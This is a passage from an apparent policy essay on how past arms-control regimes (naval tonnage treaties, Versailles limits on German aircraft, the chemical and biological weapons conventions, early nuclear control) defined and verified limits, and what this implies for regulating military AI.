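A ship's displacement in tons can be estimated by multiplying its length, width and draft in feet by its fullness, the share of the surrounding box that the hull fills, and dividing by 35, because 35 cubic feet of seawater weigh about one ton. A hull 700 feet long and 100 feet wide, with a draft of 30 feet and a fullness of 0.58, displaces 34,800 tons. This check could catch a ship of twice the permitted size but not a small violation. Understating that hull's draft by one foot would hide about 1,160 tons. Draft was also the hardest dimension to observe, because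 the treaty measured a ship with its crew and ammunition aboard but no fuel, and ships seldom float in that condition.

Sources disagree on how well the parties complied. The 1968 study concluded that they had honored the naval treaties, and that Japanese records did not support rumors of secret island fortresses. Naval Gazing (2019), a naval history blog, finds extensive cheating but still considers the treaties' poor reputation unfair. The 1968 study looks too generous about the size of individual ships. It dismissed the charge that Germany, which had signed its own naval agreement with Britain in 1935, built oversized battleships, but the Bismarck, announced at 35,000 tons, displaced more than 40,000. Exceeding the limits on a fleet's total size by building an extra battleship would have been much harder to hide than adding a few thousand tons to one, because a battleship takes years to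 build in a shipyard.

The same study found no link between inspection and compliance. The Versailles treaty gave the Allies inspectors in Germany, and Germany broke it far more often than anyone broke the naval treaties. This comparison does not show that inspectors are useless, because the victors sent them to a country that had not freely agreed to disarm and had strong reasons to cheat.

#### Cruisers and the end of the system

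Navies responded to the caps by building ships the caps did not cover. The treaty counted any warship other than a carrier as a capital ship if it exceeded 10,000 tons or had guns above 8 inches. It did not limit the number of warships within those limits. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931) criticizes the conference for thereby creating the 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns, a type that European experience in the war had not justified but that every navy now needed. The 1930 treaty extended tonnage limits to smaller classes of ship.

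The system ended because Japan no longer wanted it. By the 1930s many Japanese saw the ratio as a mark of Western superiority, and Japan's leaders wanted an empire in Asia that the limits might obstruct. American officers were too attached to the ratio to seriously explore another formula. The United States also had little to threaten Japan with, since its fleet was below the treaty limits and the public opposed building more ships. Japan gave the required two years' notice in December 1934, and the Washington treaty expired at the end of 1936.

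A second London treaty, signed that year without Japan, dropped ratios and limited the size and guns of individual ships. It lowered the maximum gun calibre for battleships to 14 inches, provided the other Washington powers agreed. Members had to exchange details of each new ship at least four months before laying the keel, and they could exceed the limits if a country outside the treaty did so first.

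### Was the problem wartime use?

Lamberth and Scharre argue that the rules on aircraft and submarines failed because of how the weapons were used in war, not because states were unable to define those weapons or leave civilian uses alone. If air defenses had been stronger, or merchant ships easier for a submarine to stop safely, the rules might have held. Lamberth and Scharre draw an encouraging lesson for AI, that states could limit particular weapons made from a general-purpose technology and leave the technology itself unrestricted.

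The first half of the argument is sound, since nobody in 1915 or 1940 doubted what a submarine was. But these cases hardly tested whether states could separate military from civilian use. Submarines had almost no civilian use, as Ding and Dafoe note, and in 1907 there was no airline industry to protect. AI, by contrast, already has a very large civilian industry.

The naval treaties support the view that limits were weakest when they governed wartime use. They limited what navies built in peacetime, and a party at war could suspend most of its obligations, so commanders never had to choose between obeying the tonnage limits and saving their ships. The treaties also covered large ships that took years to build, and only five countries needed to agree. Their success is therefore better evidence about battleships than about limits on weapons systems in general. Cheap drones, for example, are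 small, quick to build and available to many countries.

They also qualify Royse's more pessimistic theory that no state has ever voluntarily given up an effective weapon to its own disadvantage. Battleships were effective, and the United States, Britain and Japan scrapped them or stopped building them. The ratio made this possible because each navy gave up strength while its rivals did the same. Royse's theory holds if "disadvantage" means becoming weaker relative to a rival, but that reading leaves considerable room for arms control.

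Poor forecasting explains only some of the failures. The negotiators of 1907 could not have known how easily bombers would reach cities, and the drafters of the 1899 ban on gas shells did not anticipate that Germany would release gas from canisters. But poor forecasting does not explain why the submarine rules of 1930 and 1936 failed. Their drafters had seen the First World War and knew that a submarine that surfaced to give warning, as the rules required, might be sunk. They kept the requirement because Britain could not get submarines banned and nobody wanted to declare attacks on merchant crews lawful.

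When negotiators could not tell how a technology would develop, they tried putting time limits on their agreements. The five-year limit on the balloon ban let the air powers abandon it just as bombing became practical. The Washington treaty handled uncertainty better by keeping its limits in force while requiring a conference after eight years to consider technical developments. It also classed every aircraft carrier then afloat or under construction as experimental, so a navy could replace one at any age, within its tonnage limit, instead of waiting the usual 20 years.

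## Civil aircraft after 1919: an attempt to limit the underlying capability

The naval treaties limited warships but put almost no limits on merchant ships. The Allies went further with German aviation after the First World War. They banned Germany from having an air force and then, to protect that ban, limited the speed, altitude and load of German civil aircraft. This is a rare case of capability control on a product of the combustion engine. At the World Disarmament Conference of 1932–34, several governments proposed controls on civil aviation that would also have applied to themselves.

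### The Versailles air clauses

Under the 1919 Treaty of Versailles, as printed in the US State Department's *Section III.—Air clauses (Art. 198 to 202)*, Germany could have no military or naval air force and no airships. It had to hand over its military aircraft, along with their engines, bombsights and radios, and the plants that made hydrogen for airships. For six months it could not make or import any aircraft, aircraft engines or parts. After that, Germany was free to build civil aircraft, but the treaty did not define them.

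The treaty came into force on January 10, 1920, so the building ban should have ended that July. The Allies extended it because they doubted that Germany had given everything up. *Zulassung und Kennzeichnung der deutschen Zivilflugzeuge 1914-1934* (Vocke, 1981), a history of German civil aircraft registration, confirms that they had grounds for suspicion. Inspectors caught firms storing spare engines behind false walls. Some firms cut the Allied approval stamps out of crashed aircraft and fitted them to better ones. In May 1921 the Allies threatened to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, and Germany banned aircraft construction indefinitely. The manufacturer Junkers kept some of its skilled workers busy making suitcases and cutlery from aircraft metal.

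By February 1922 the inspectors had counted 190 aircraft built or under construction in breach of the ban, including about 100 Junkers F 13s, a new all-metal airliner. The manufacturers replied that the Allies had already approved these types as civil. The Allies eventually claimed a quarter of the aircraft and agreed to release the rest when the ban ended, but even this was hard to carry out because many of the F 13s had already gone to buyers in the United States, Colombia and elsewhere.

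### The nine rules of 1922

The Allies lifted the building ban on May 5, 1922, and replaced it with nine rules for telling civil aircraft from military ones. They could have asked only whether an aircraft carried weapons, but they were worried about aircraft that Germany could arm later. Laurent Eynac, the French under-secretary for air, thought German industry could soon build between 5,000 and 20,000 commercial airplanes. According to Papers Past's *German Air Traffic*, a newspaper report of July 1922, the rules classed an airplane as military, and therefore prohibited it, if it could do any of the following:

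- fly without a pilot
- take military fittings
- climb to 4,000 meters
- fly faster than 170 kilometers an hour (at a height of 2,000 meters)
- carry more than 600 kilograms, including the crew and instruments
- carry more than a prescribed amount of fuel, which limited its range

Rigid airships could not exceed 30,000 cubic meters, semi-rigid ones 25,000 and non-rigid ones 20,000. The rules also restricted engine power, which Vocke considers the main limit because a weaker engine reduced an aircraft's speed, rate of climb, maximum altitude and load. The last two rules required Germany to declare its aircraft factories, register every aircraft, pilot and student pilot, and keep no more spare engines than civil flying needed.

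The Staaken E 4/20, finished in September 1920, shows how the rules worked. It was an all-metal, four-engine airliner for 12 to 18 passengers, and it exceeded the limits on both speed and load. It could fly at over 200 kilometers an hour, nearly as fast as the best fighters of 1920, and 12 passengers at 75 kilograms each would weigh 900 kilograms without the crew. Although it had no weapons, the Allies ordered it destroyed, and it was scrapped in November 1922. The Dornier Komet II, a smaller single-engine airliner, met the limits. On December 31, 1922, a Komet II became the first German aircraft to land in England since the war, and it received a friendly welcome.

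#### Checking designs before construction

A small Committee of Guarantee, led by a British air force officer, enforced the rules. German manufacturers had to send it a description of each aircraft before they started building. The committee compared the design with the limits, published the types it approved and inspected the factories. Manufacturers often submitted several designs they had no definite plans to build, to keep their options open. The inspections let foreign officers see much of Germany's technology, although Vocke finds that the Allies made surprisingly little use of what they learned.

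The Allies had an easier task with finished aircraft than with the factories that supplied the German army. An inspector could measure an airplane's speed without guessing how its owner meant to use it. In the factories, inspectors had to separate machinery for general use from machinery made specially for war, as Vaynman and Volpe note, citing the historian Richard Shuster. Many machines could serve both purposes, and the firm Rhein-Metall produced artillery under the guise of railway equipment.

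#### What the limits cost

Felix Kasinger, director of the German aircraft manufacturers' association, complained that no sharp line yet separated military from civil aircraft. In Papers Past's *German Aircraft*, a July 1922 report, he also argued that the limits on power made flying dangerous. The airlines' international association held that an aircraft should need only two-thirds of its engine power for normal flight, leaving a third in reserve for bad weather. Kasinger had an obvious commercial interest, but his point about safety was serious. According to the same report, the rules made useless almost every commercial aircraft German firms had designed since the war.

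The Allies also applied the limits to aircraft they had previously approved. They condemned six old Rumpler biplanes that the national survey office used for aerial photography, though by 1922 aircraft of that age had little military value. Of the 135 German civil aircraft the Allies had approved by March 1921, 122 were former military machines.

In March 1924 Germany asked for looser rules because aviation had progressed, and Allied experts unanimously agreed to some changes after hearing its case. *German aviation restrictions* (1925), in Hansard, the record of the British Parliament, lists the most important ones. From June 1925 a civil aircraft could fly at 180 kilometers an hour instead of 170, and carry 900 kilograms instead of 600. The Staaken airliner would still have failed to meet the limits. According to *Germany's Air Strength* (1925), a report in the New Zealand newspaper the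 Press, Chancellor Hans Luther rejected the new rules too, arguing that the treaty did not authorize such conditions.

### Designing around the limits and moving abroad

German designers adapted to the rules. Junkers designed its G 24 airliner for one powerful engine, which the rules did not allow, and built it with three weak ones. The company planned to sell it to foreign airlines, which could put a single large engine in the nose. Other designers turned to very small aircraft. *Structural Details of German Light Airplanes* (Schrenk, 1930) says that the political restrictions and German experience in gliding made Germany the home of the light airplane.

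Other firms moved abroad, where the German government paid manufacturers to open branches so that they would not fall behind. Junkers went to Russia and Sweden, Dornier to Switzerland and Italy, Rohrbach to Denmark and Heinkel to Sweden. Laurent Eynac admitted in 1922 that German construction abroad was a "delicate point". The treaty forbade Germany to import military aircraft, but the Allies had no authority over a factory in Russia. In December 1922 Junkers agreed with the Soviet government to set one up at Fili, near Moscow. Its Swedish subsidiary built 23 K 30s, a military version of the G 24.

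The German army also trained pilots abroad. From the mid-1920s until 1933 it ran a secret flying school at Lipetsk, in Soviet Russia, where its airmen practiced with the combat aircraft they could not fly at home. Ernst Brandenburg, a former major who had led bombing raids on London in 1917, ran the German transport ministry's aviation department and had the army's confidence. The national and state governments also bought large shares in the new airports. An investigator quoted in the New Zealand Herald's *Germany's Air Strength* (1925) called this a barely disguised subsidy, but nothing in the treaty prevented it.

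### The Paris Air Agreement of 1926

The Allies also had a commercial reason to settle, since airlines crossing central Europe needed to fly over Germany. After French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr in 1923, Germany required special permission for commercial flights over its territory and confiscated 14 French aircraft, according to the US State Department's *Aerial navigation (Art. 313 to 320)*. Relations improved with the Locarno treaties of 1925, in which Germany accepted its western borders. On May 22, 1926, Germany reached an agreement on its civil aviation with Belgium, Britain, France, Italy and Japan in Paris. It signed a separate air navigation convention with France the same day.

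The Paris Air Agreement abolished the nine rules and withdrew the Committee of Guarantee. Germany still could not have an air force. It also had to ban pilotless aircraft and aircraft with armor, weapons or fittings for them. An airplane with the technical characteristics of a modern fighter needed a special license, which the government could grant only for races, record attempts and preparation for them. The agreement named the characteristics to consider, including speed, climb, ceiling and the ratio of weight to engine power, but it gave no figures. The standard could therefore rise as fighters improved, but it left more to judgment, and the German government itself issued the licenses.

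Germany also could not subsidize sport flying, and could subsidize commercial aviation only as far as its "normal development" required. It could allow at most six members of its armed forces a year to fly privately, up to a total of 36, at their own expense. Up to 36 others who already had licenses could keep flying. Germany had to keep lists of its factories, aircraft, engines and pilots for the League of Nations.

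The licensing rule covered fighters, but an airliner is more like a bomber, because both carry heavy loads over long distances. A large airliner needed no special license if it had no bomb racks or other military fittings. German commercial aviation grew rapidly after 1926, and in March 1935 the Nazi government announced that Germany had an air force again. That air force used the Junkers Ju 52, the best-known German airliner of the 1930s, as a bomber and a transport, and Ju 52s took part in the bombing of Guernica in 1937. In Japan, Mitsubishi built six bombers based on the Junkers G 38, a four-engined airliner. Engines moved from civil to military use even more easily. In the mid-1930s a British firm sold Germany 80 aircraft engines, and Time reported that the British government dismissed a French warning that they could power bombers.

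### Airliners at the World Disarmament Conference

By the time the conference opened in Geneva in February 1932, its planners had spent several years trying to separate civil from military aviation, using the rules for Germany as one starting point. They concluded that countries could not safely reduce their air forces unless something prevented them from using airliners for war. If every country scrapped its bombers, the one with the most airliners would have the strongest bombing force. Merchant ships posed the same problem for naval disarmament.

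André Tardieu, the French war minister, proposed placing civil air transport under international control and creating an international police force. France set out the aviation plan in the League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (1932). Each country could keep civil aircraft below a certain weight. Only new international bodies, called International Air Transport Unions, could own heavier transport aircraft, which international companies would operate. The unions would choose pilots from all member countries and divide orders for new aircraft among those countries' factories. The League could requisition the aircraft at any time, but member states would promise never to seize them.

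The French government argued that this would protect other countries without slowing technical progress, because the unions could make their airliners as large and powerful as they liked. The plan still needed a threshold for national aircraft, and the memorandum conceded that a weight limit might not be enough without a limit on engine power. Airliners would also be parked at airports in every member country, and the plan relied on each government's promise not to seize them, which a government preparing for war could break.

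In Britain, international control of aviation appealed to people who wanted neither an air force equal to their rivals' nor complete disarmament, and *World police for world peace* (2009) finds that it had some surprising supporters. The British government was more cautious. In February 1933 its delegate, Anthony Eden, told the conference that abolishing air forces would require international control of civil aviation. But when a member of Parliament asked in 1935 whether Britain had ever proposed internationalizing civil aviation, Eden pointed to proposals for "effective supervision" to prevent its military misuse (Hansard, 1935).

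The American delegate, Hugh Gibson, replied to Eden in 1933 that geography made international control of civil aviation neither practical nor desirable for the United States, according to Papers Past's *Regulation of Aviation*. That April, Argentina, Canada, Japan and the United States jointly declared such control unacceptable outside Europe (Hansard, 1934). A purely European scheme would have left out two of the largest air powers. Some also doubted France's sincerity. A contemporary claimed that the plan's designers never intended to disarm, and *France and the World Disarmament Conference* finds support for this claim in the French archives.

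Germany withdrew in October 1933, and the conference petered out the following year without a treaty. In June 1935, three months after Germany announced its new air force, Eden told Parliament that pressing for more talks on the aviation plan would serve no useful purpose.

### Why the limits applied only to Germany

The Allies gave up the performance rules nine years before Germany's new air force appeared in public, so German rearmament does not prove that the rules failed. While the rules lasted, they kept aircraft such as the Staaken airliner from flying in Germany, but German firms with factories abroad preserved the knowledge needed to build them. The Allies could have prevented this only with the cooperation of the Soviet Union, Sweden and the other host countries, several of which wanted the factories.

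The rules show that officials can turn concern about military potential into numerical limits and check designs against them. But aircraft improved so quickly that the Allies had to revise the limits within about three years. Raising a limit to suit new airliners also allows better makeshift bombers, while keeping it unchanged holds back the civil industry. Rapid improvement also makes it difficult to set the compute limits proposed for AI training.

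Britain and France did not bear that burden in the 1920s, because their own manufacturers were free to build faster aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe caution that when victors impose limits on a defeated country, the difference in power may explain the result better than the technology does. The occupiers' cap on German industry in 1946 has the same weakness as evidence. The 1932 conference came closer to testing whether countries would accept such limits on themselves, but it never chose a number, and the French memorandum gave the maximum weight for national aircraft only as "x".

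## Chemicals and biology: the same substance allowed or banned by its purpose

The limits on German aircraft went out of date within about three years because they described the airplanes of 1922. The first modern ban on poison gas was tied just as closely to the weapons of its day. *Early Regulation of Chemical Weapons* reports that 27 countries signed an agreement against gas projectiles at the Hague conference of 1899. The text, published by the ICRC as *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, covered only "projectiles the sole object of which" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gas. A shell that also scattered metal had a second purpose, so it fell outside this wording. In October 1914, German guns fired shells at Neuve-Chapelle that combined shrapnel with an irritant powder.

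On April 22, 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened almost 6,000 steel cylinders and let the wind carry more than 150 tons of chlorine, which the German dye industry made in bulk, into the Allied trenches. Because the attack used no projectiles, it fell outside the wording of the declaration, but it was hard to reconcile with the rest of the law. As lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases, 1899* explains, the declaration applied older customary rules against poison to "a particular instrument of warfare", and the Hague rules on land warfare contained the same ban on poison. By 1916 both sides were firing gas shells, which the declaration did forbid, so better drafting would probably not have kept gas out of the war.

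The Geneva Protocol of 1925 dropped the reference to projectiles. It forbids the use in war of poisonous gases, similar liquids and materials, and bacteriological weapons. Armies could still make and store gas, and many countries joined on condition that they could reply in kind. Italy, a party, used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36, and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s. The main powers in Europe held large stocks during the Second World War but did not use them on each other's armies, probably more from fear of retaliation than because of the protocol. Japan, which had not ratified the protocol, used gas against China, which had little means of retaliating.

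### The purpose criterion

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans possession as well as use. A simple list of forbidden substances would have created two problems. Governments could have invented poisons that were not on it, and a list long enough to include the gases of the First World War would have banned chlorine, which waterworks use to disinfect drinking water. The negotiators wrote a purpose criterion instead. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty, calls it the "general purpose criterion" in the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?*. It works in three steps:

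1. Is the chemical toxic? The treaty counts any chemical whose action on living things can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm. It also covers precursors, the ingredients from which someone could make such a chemical.
2. What is it for? Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine and research, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not depend on toxicity (such as rocket fuel), and law enforcement.
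3. Do the type and quantity fit that purpose? A laboratory that tests gas masks may need a few grams of nerve agent. It cannot explain a few tons.

A toxic chemical that fails the second or third step is a chemical weapon, even if it is still in a drum. The OPCW's text of the definition also covers munitions and devices "specifically designed" to do harm with toxic chemicals, so an empty gas shell is a chemical weapon too. The convention therefore applies a purpose test to chemicals, which have many uses, and a weapons-system limit to shells, which have only one.

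A recent poisoning shows why the criterion is useful. On February 14, 2026, five European governments announced that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been killed with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. Chemists began making it in the 1990s in the search for new painkillers, but gave up on it because the gap between a useful dose and a fatal one was too small. Epibatidine is more toxic than the nerve agent VX, yet it is on none of the convention's lists. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people through its toxicity is a chemical weapon, even if it is not listed.

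The purpose test is only as clear as the list of permitted purposes, and law enforcement has caused the most trouble. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an anesthetic into a Moscow theater to end a hostage siege, and more than 120 hostages died, nearly all from the gas. The convention's members did not decide until December 2021 that spraying such drugs as an aerosol is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose.

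### Schedules, declarations and inspections

Inspectors cannot observe a purpose, so the convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. The schedules determine what companies must declare and what inspectors visit. Whether a chemical is banned still depends on its purpose, and this criterion applies to every toxic chemical, listed or not.

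| Category | Examples | What must be declared | OPCW inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: little or no peaceful use | Sarin, VX, ricin | Nearly all production; a country may hold at most 1 metric ton in total | 11 |
| Schedule 2: limited commercial use | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both inks and mustard gas | Amounts above 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 ton a year, depending on the chemical | 49 |
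| Schedule 3: large-scale commercial use | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Production above 30 tons a year | 10 |
| Other chemical plants | Most organic chemicals on no schedule | Production above 200 tons a year, or 30 tons if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 130 |

The thresholds rise as civilian use becomes more common, which keeps the burden on industry tolerable. The last category covers plants that make no suspicious chemicals but have equipment that could make them. Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member country, but none did in the convention's first 25 years.

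#### Phosgene and chlorine under the rules

Phosgene caused most of the gas deaths of the First World War, and industry now uses it to make plastics. It meets the first part of the test because it is toxic, but a plastics factory that makes it for its own products has a permitted purpose. The factory must declare its production if it exceeds 30 tons a year, and inspectors can visit if it exceeds 200. They check that the plant does what its owner declared and is not making a Schedule 1 chemical.

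The third step is to compare quantities. A ton of polycarbonate, a clear plastic, takes about 0.39 tons of phosgene, so a plant that sells 10,000 tons of plastic needs about 3,900 tons. If it makes 5,000 tons of phosgene, about 1,100 tons need another explanation, such as waste or a second product. But Schedule 3 declarations give production only in broad ranges, and both figures fall between 1,000 and 10,000 tons. Inspectors would need the plant's own records to find the difference, and for Schedule 3 chemicals they can see those records only if the host government agrees that it would help. Storage is a better sign. Phosgene is dangerous to keep and most plants use it as soon as they make it, so full cylinders at an army depot would be hard to explain.

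Chlorine is not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, and because it is not an organic chemical, its producers do not have to declare it as "other" production. Industry makes tens of millions of tons a year. A cylinder of chlorine at a waterworks is legal, but it becomes a chemical weapon when someone acquires it to drop on people. That is a clear violation under the purpose criterion, but no one could have foreseen it from the declarations.

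### What the chemical convention has achieved

Eight countries declared 72,304 metric tons of chemical agents and destroyed all of it, according to NACWC, India's national authority for the convention. The United States finished last, in July 2023. Fourteen countries declared 97 production plants, destroyed 74 and converted 23 to peaceful use. Japan is still clearing the weapons it abandoned in China, and by the end of January 2026 it had destroyed 149,378 of 174,417 declared items. These results depended on governments that were willing to declare what they had and had come to see little military value in it.

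Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tons of chemicals, which other countries helped remove and destroy, but it hid part of its program and began using chlorine as a weapon. OPCW investigators concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped two chlorine cylinders on apartment buildings in Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people. In January 2026 they reported that a helicopter had dropped at least one pressurized cylinder on a cave system at Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people.

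Inspectors learned much more after the Assad government fell in December 2024. As of March 2026, the OPCW had resolved only 7 of the 26 problems it had found in Syria's declarations, and more than 100 sites might have been part of the program. In January its team went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, but was told they had been taken to a scrapyard a month earlier. AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that in May inspectors found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets. The UN's disarmament chief says in Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Analyzing 34 Sealed Boxes of Documents Handed Over from Syria* that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. In eleven years of inspections under Assad, the OPCW had formed the right suspicions but could not settle them because his government obstructed its inspectors.

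The OPCW has confirmed CS, a tear gas, in several samples from battlefields in Ukraine. Using tear gas as a method of warfare is illegal, but the OPCW's members have given the organization a standing mandate to identify attackers only in Syria. The OPCW also plans to increase its routine industry inspections from 200 in 2025 to 210 in 2026 and 241 in 2027, but it warns that travel costs and insecurity may prevent it from completing the 2026 plan.

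### Biological weapons: a similar rule without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, was the earlier of the two treaties and already restricted substances by purpose. Members may not make or keep microbes or toxins in kinds or amounts that medicine, protection or other peaceful work cannot justify, or have weapons designed to spread them. The convention has 189 parties, but it has no inspectors and does not legally require members to make declarations.

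The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three founding sponsors, took advantage of this. After joining, it built the largest biological weapons program in history, with tens of thousands of workers, partly under cover of a civilian pharmaceutical organization. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

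Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the convention's meetings since 2006, judges the convention more favorably in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). He notes that biological weapons never became widespread, though many had feared they would, and credits the convention with a major part in this. It is hard to say how large a part, because most armies gave up little by renouncing weapons that act slowly and can infect the side that releases them.

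#### Why the protocol failed in 2001

In 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol that would have provided for declarations and site visits. The talks collapsed in the summer of 2001, when the new American administration withdrew its support. American officials argued that the visits would miss a determined cheat while exposing the secrets of drug companies and defensive research. Daley lists commercial confidentiality, biodefense and export controls as the main political disputes.

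Some of these disputes had also arisen over chemicals, and governments had resolved them. The American chemical industry supported the chemical convention and helped test its inspections, while drug companies resisted routine visits. Part of the reason is that biotechnology, as Vaynman and Volpe class it, is deeply integrated into civilian industry and its military uses are hard to distinguish from civilian ones. A chemical arsenal takes tons of material, so a limit in tons can constrain it. But microbes multiply, so a state could keep a single vial, which any hospital laboratory might also have, and grow a weapon from it within days or weeks. A stockpile limit low enough to prevent that would also stop ordinary research.

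Inspectors would therefore have to judge purpose from how a laboratory works, including its experiments, staff and customers, which is the information companies and defense ministries want to protect. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security is severe here. The talks ended when they did because of the politics of 2001, but because of the technology, negotiators already had little to offer that was both useful and safe.

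#### Where the talks stand in 2026

Members returned to the subject in 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the convention. According to Arms Control Today (2024), they did so partly because Russia accused the United States and Ukraine that year of biological weapons activity. The group decides by consensus, and Iran and Russia have raised the most objections, although the United States has also questioned references to "legally-binding" measures. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that members also remain divided over export controls, one of the issues that troubled the talks before 2001.

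By late August 2026, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 percent of the text of their final report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding." The last session opened on December 7. Secretary-General António Guterres reminded the delegates that the convention still has no way to verify compliance, as reported in The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

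Even with complete agreement, that would not change soon. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) recommends a second working group, which would develop declarations and methods for on-site and off-site checks, and report to a conference due in 2032. The chairman has been looking for ways to put some decisions into effect at next year's conference instead. In August delegates settled most of the second group's topics. According to a United Nations transcript, three of the agreed topics follow the convention's own definition: prohibited activities, agents and their quantities, and equipment and means of delivery. Members are still working out how to check the purpose criterion they adopted in 1972.

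### What a purpose criterion would need for AI

A purpose criterion for AI would leave civilian industry free and would not go out of date as the technology improves, which is one reason some experts would regulate AI by its intended use and effects. Enforcing it would require quantities that help indicate purpose, places to inspect and evidence of intent.

Compute can be counted, but the amount used to train a model reveals little about the model's purpose. A model that plans air strikes does not necessarily take more operations to train than one that writes software. Once trained, a model resembles a microbe more than a chemical, because one copy is enough to make any number of others. Daley points out that a monitor who discovers a forbidden training run after someone has copied the model has learned about it too late for the discovery to serve as a warning.

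Inspectors could visit the data centers that train the largest models, but permitted and forbidden work can share the same equipment there, as in a biology laboratory. Inspectors would have no obvious place to look for the small models that guide drones, because an engineer can adapt one on an ordinary computer.

Evidence of intent would have to come from how a model is adapted and used, since a general model provides little evidence by itself. Further training on images of enemy vehicles and a connection to a drone's weapon release would be strong evidence. Contracts, training data and test records could all help, but governments keep most of these secret. Syria's new authorities gave the OPCW more than 50,000 pages of documents in January 2026, but only because the government that had run the weapons program was no longer in power.

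States would also have to agree on what purpose to forbid. The chemical convention could build on a widely shared view that armies should not kill with poison. But armies openly use AI for logistics, translation, intelligence and targeting, and most governments consider these uses lawful. Few would therefore accept a ban on using AI for "military purposes". A narrower ban, such as one on attacking people without human approval, might win more support, but inspectors would still need a way to distinguish a drone that waits for approval from one that does not, though the two may differ by only a few lines of code.

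## Nuclear technology: a weapon banned and its key material watched

Nuclear inspectors, like inspectors at chemical plants and biology laboratories, can seldom tell from the equipment what it is for. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope (form of the element) that can sustain a chain reaction. Most nuclear power stations need fuel with 3 to 5 percent, and bomb makers want about 90 percent. The same centrifuges can produce either, by spinning uranium gas to separate out the lighter uranium-235. Reactors also turn some of their uranium into plutonium, which a chemical plant can extract for new fuel or for a weapon.

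Unlike microbes, nuclear material does not multiply, so inspectors can keep track of it by weighing it. In 1946 the United States proposed putting every step toward a bomb under international ownership. That plan failed, and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty left the nuclear industry under national control.

### The 1946 plan for international ownership

A small group of American consultants designed the plan. Their leader was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. The group included Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) argued that control was feasible because nobody could make a bomb without uranium. If atomic energy could come from clay or iron, it said, the problem would be "vastly more difficult".

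The consultants did not trust inspection alone. If countries could run mines and reactors for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to work out what each one was really for, and rivalry would tempt governments to cheat. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself. Anyone else's uranium mine would then be a warning sign, whatever its owner planned to do with the ore, because, in the report's words, "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal." The chemical and biological conventions, by contrast, use a purpose criterion.

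| Only the international authority | Countries and companies |
|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium | Radioactive tracers for medicine and research |
| Enriching uranium | Small research reactors |
| Making and extracting plutonium | Power reactors that run on "denatured" fuel, with some supervision |
| Research on atomic explosives | |

Denatured fuel contains other isotopes that make it unsuitable for a bomb but leave it useful in a reactor. The consultants estimated that a country that seized such fuel from a power reactor would need two or three years to make a few weapons. Their idea has held up well for uranium but not for plutonium, because weapons designers later found that they could use plutonium from ordinary power reactors. The consultants had expected the line between safe and dangerous work to move. They wanted the authority to do its own research, even on explosives, because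 they thought a body that only policed others would soon know too little to recognize a new danger.

The authority's plants would still have stood on national territory, like the airliners in the French plan of 1932. The consultants wanted to spread the plants out so that no country could gain a decisive advantage by seizing the ones on its soil.

Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the American proposal to the United Nations on June 14, 1946, with an added provision that no country could veto the punishment of violators. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed reversing the order, so that countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months before setting up a system of control. He also insisted on keeping the veto. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based largely on the American ideas by ten votes, with the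 Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council could not agree on it. The commission admitted stalemate in 1948, and the talks stopped in November 1949, after the first Soviet nuclear test.

The commission's scientists had found no technical reason to think control was impossible. Wu's study for the US Congress, *The Baruch Plan* (1972), criticizes the American negotiators for relying too much on a technical design and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed. The plan asked the Soviet government to give up its chance of building a bomb while the United States kept its bombs until the new system was in place. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, concludes more broadly that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when they would benefit. The 1946 talks are weak evidence for such a general claim, since only one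 side had the weapon.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, bans nuclear weapons for most countries but permits almost every step towards making them. The five countries that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 may keep their weapons, though they promise to negotiate on disarmament. Every other party promises not to make or acquire any. In return, these countries may enrich uranium and extract plutonium for peaceful purposes, provided they accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957.

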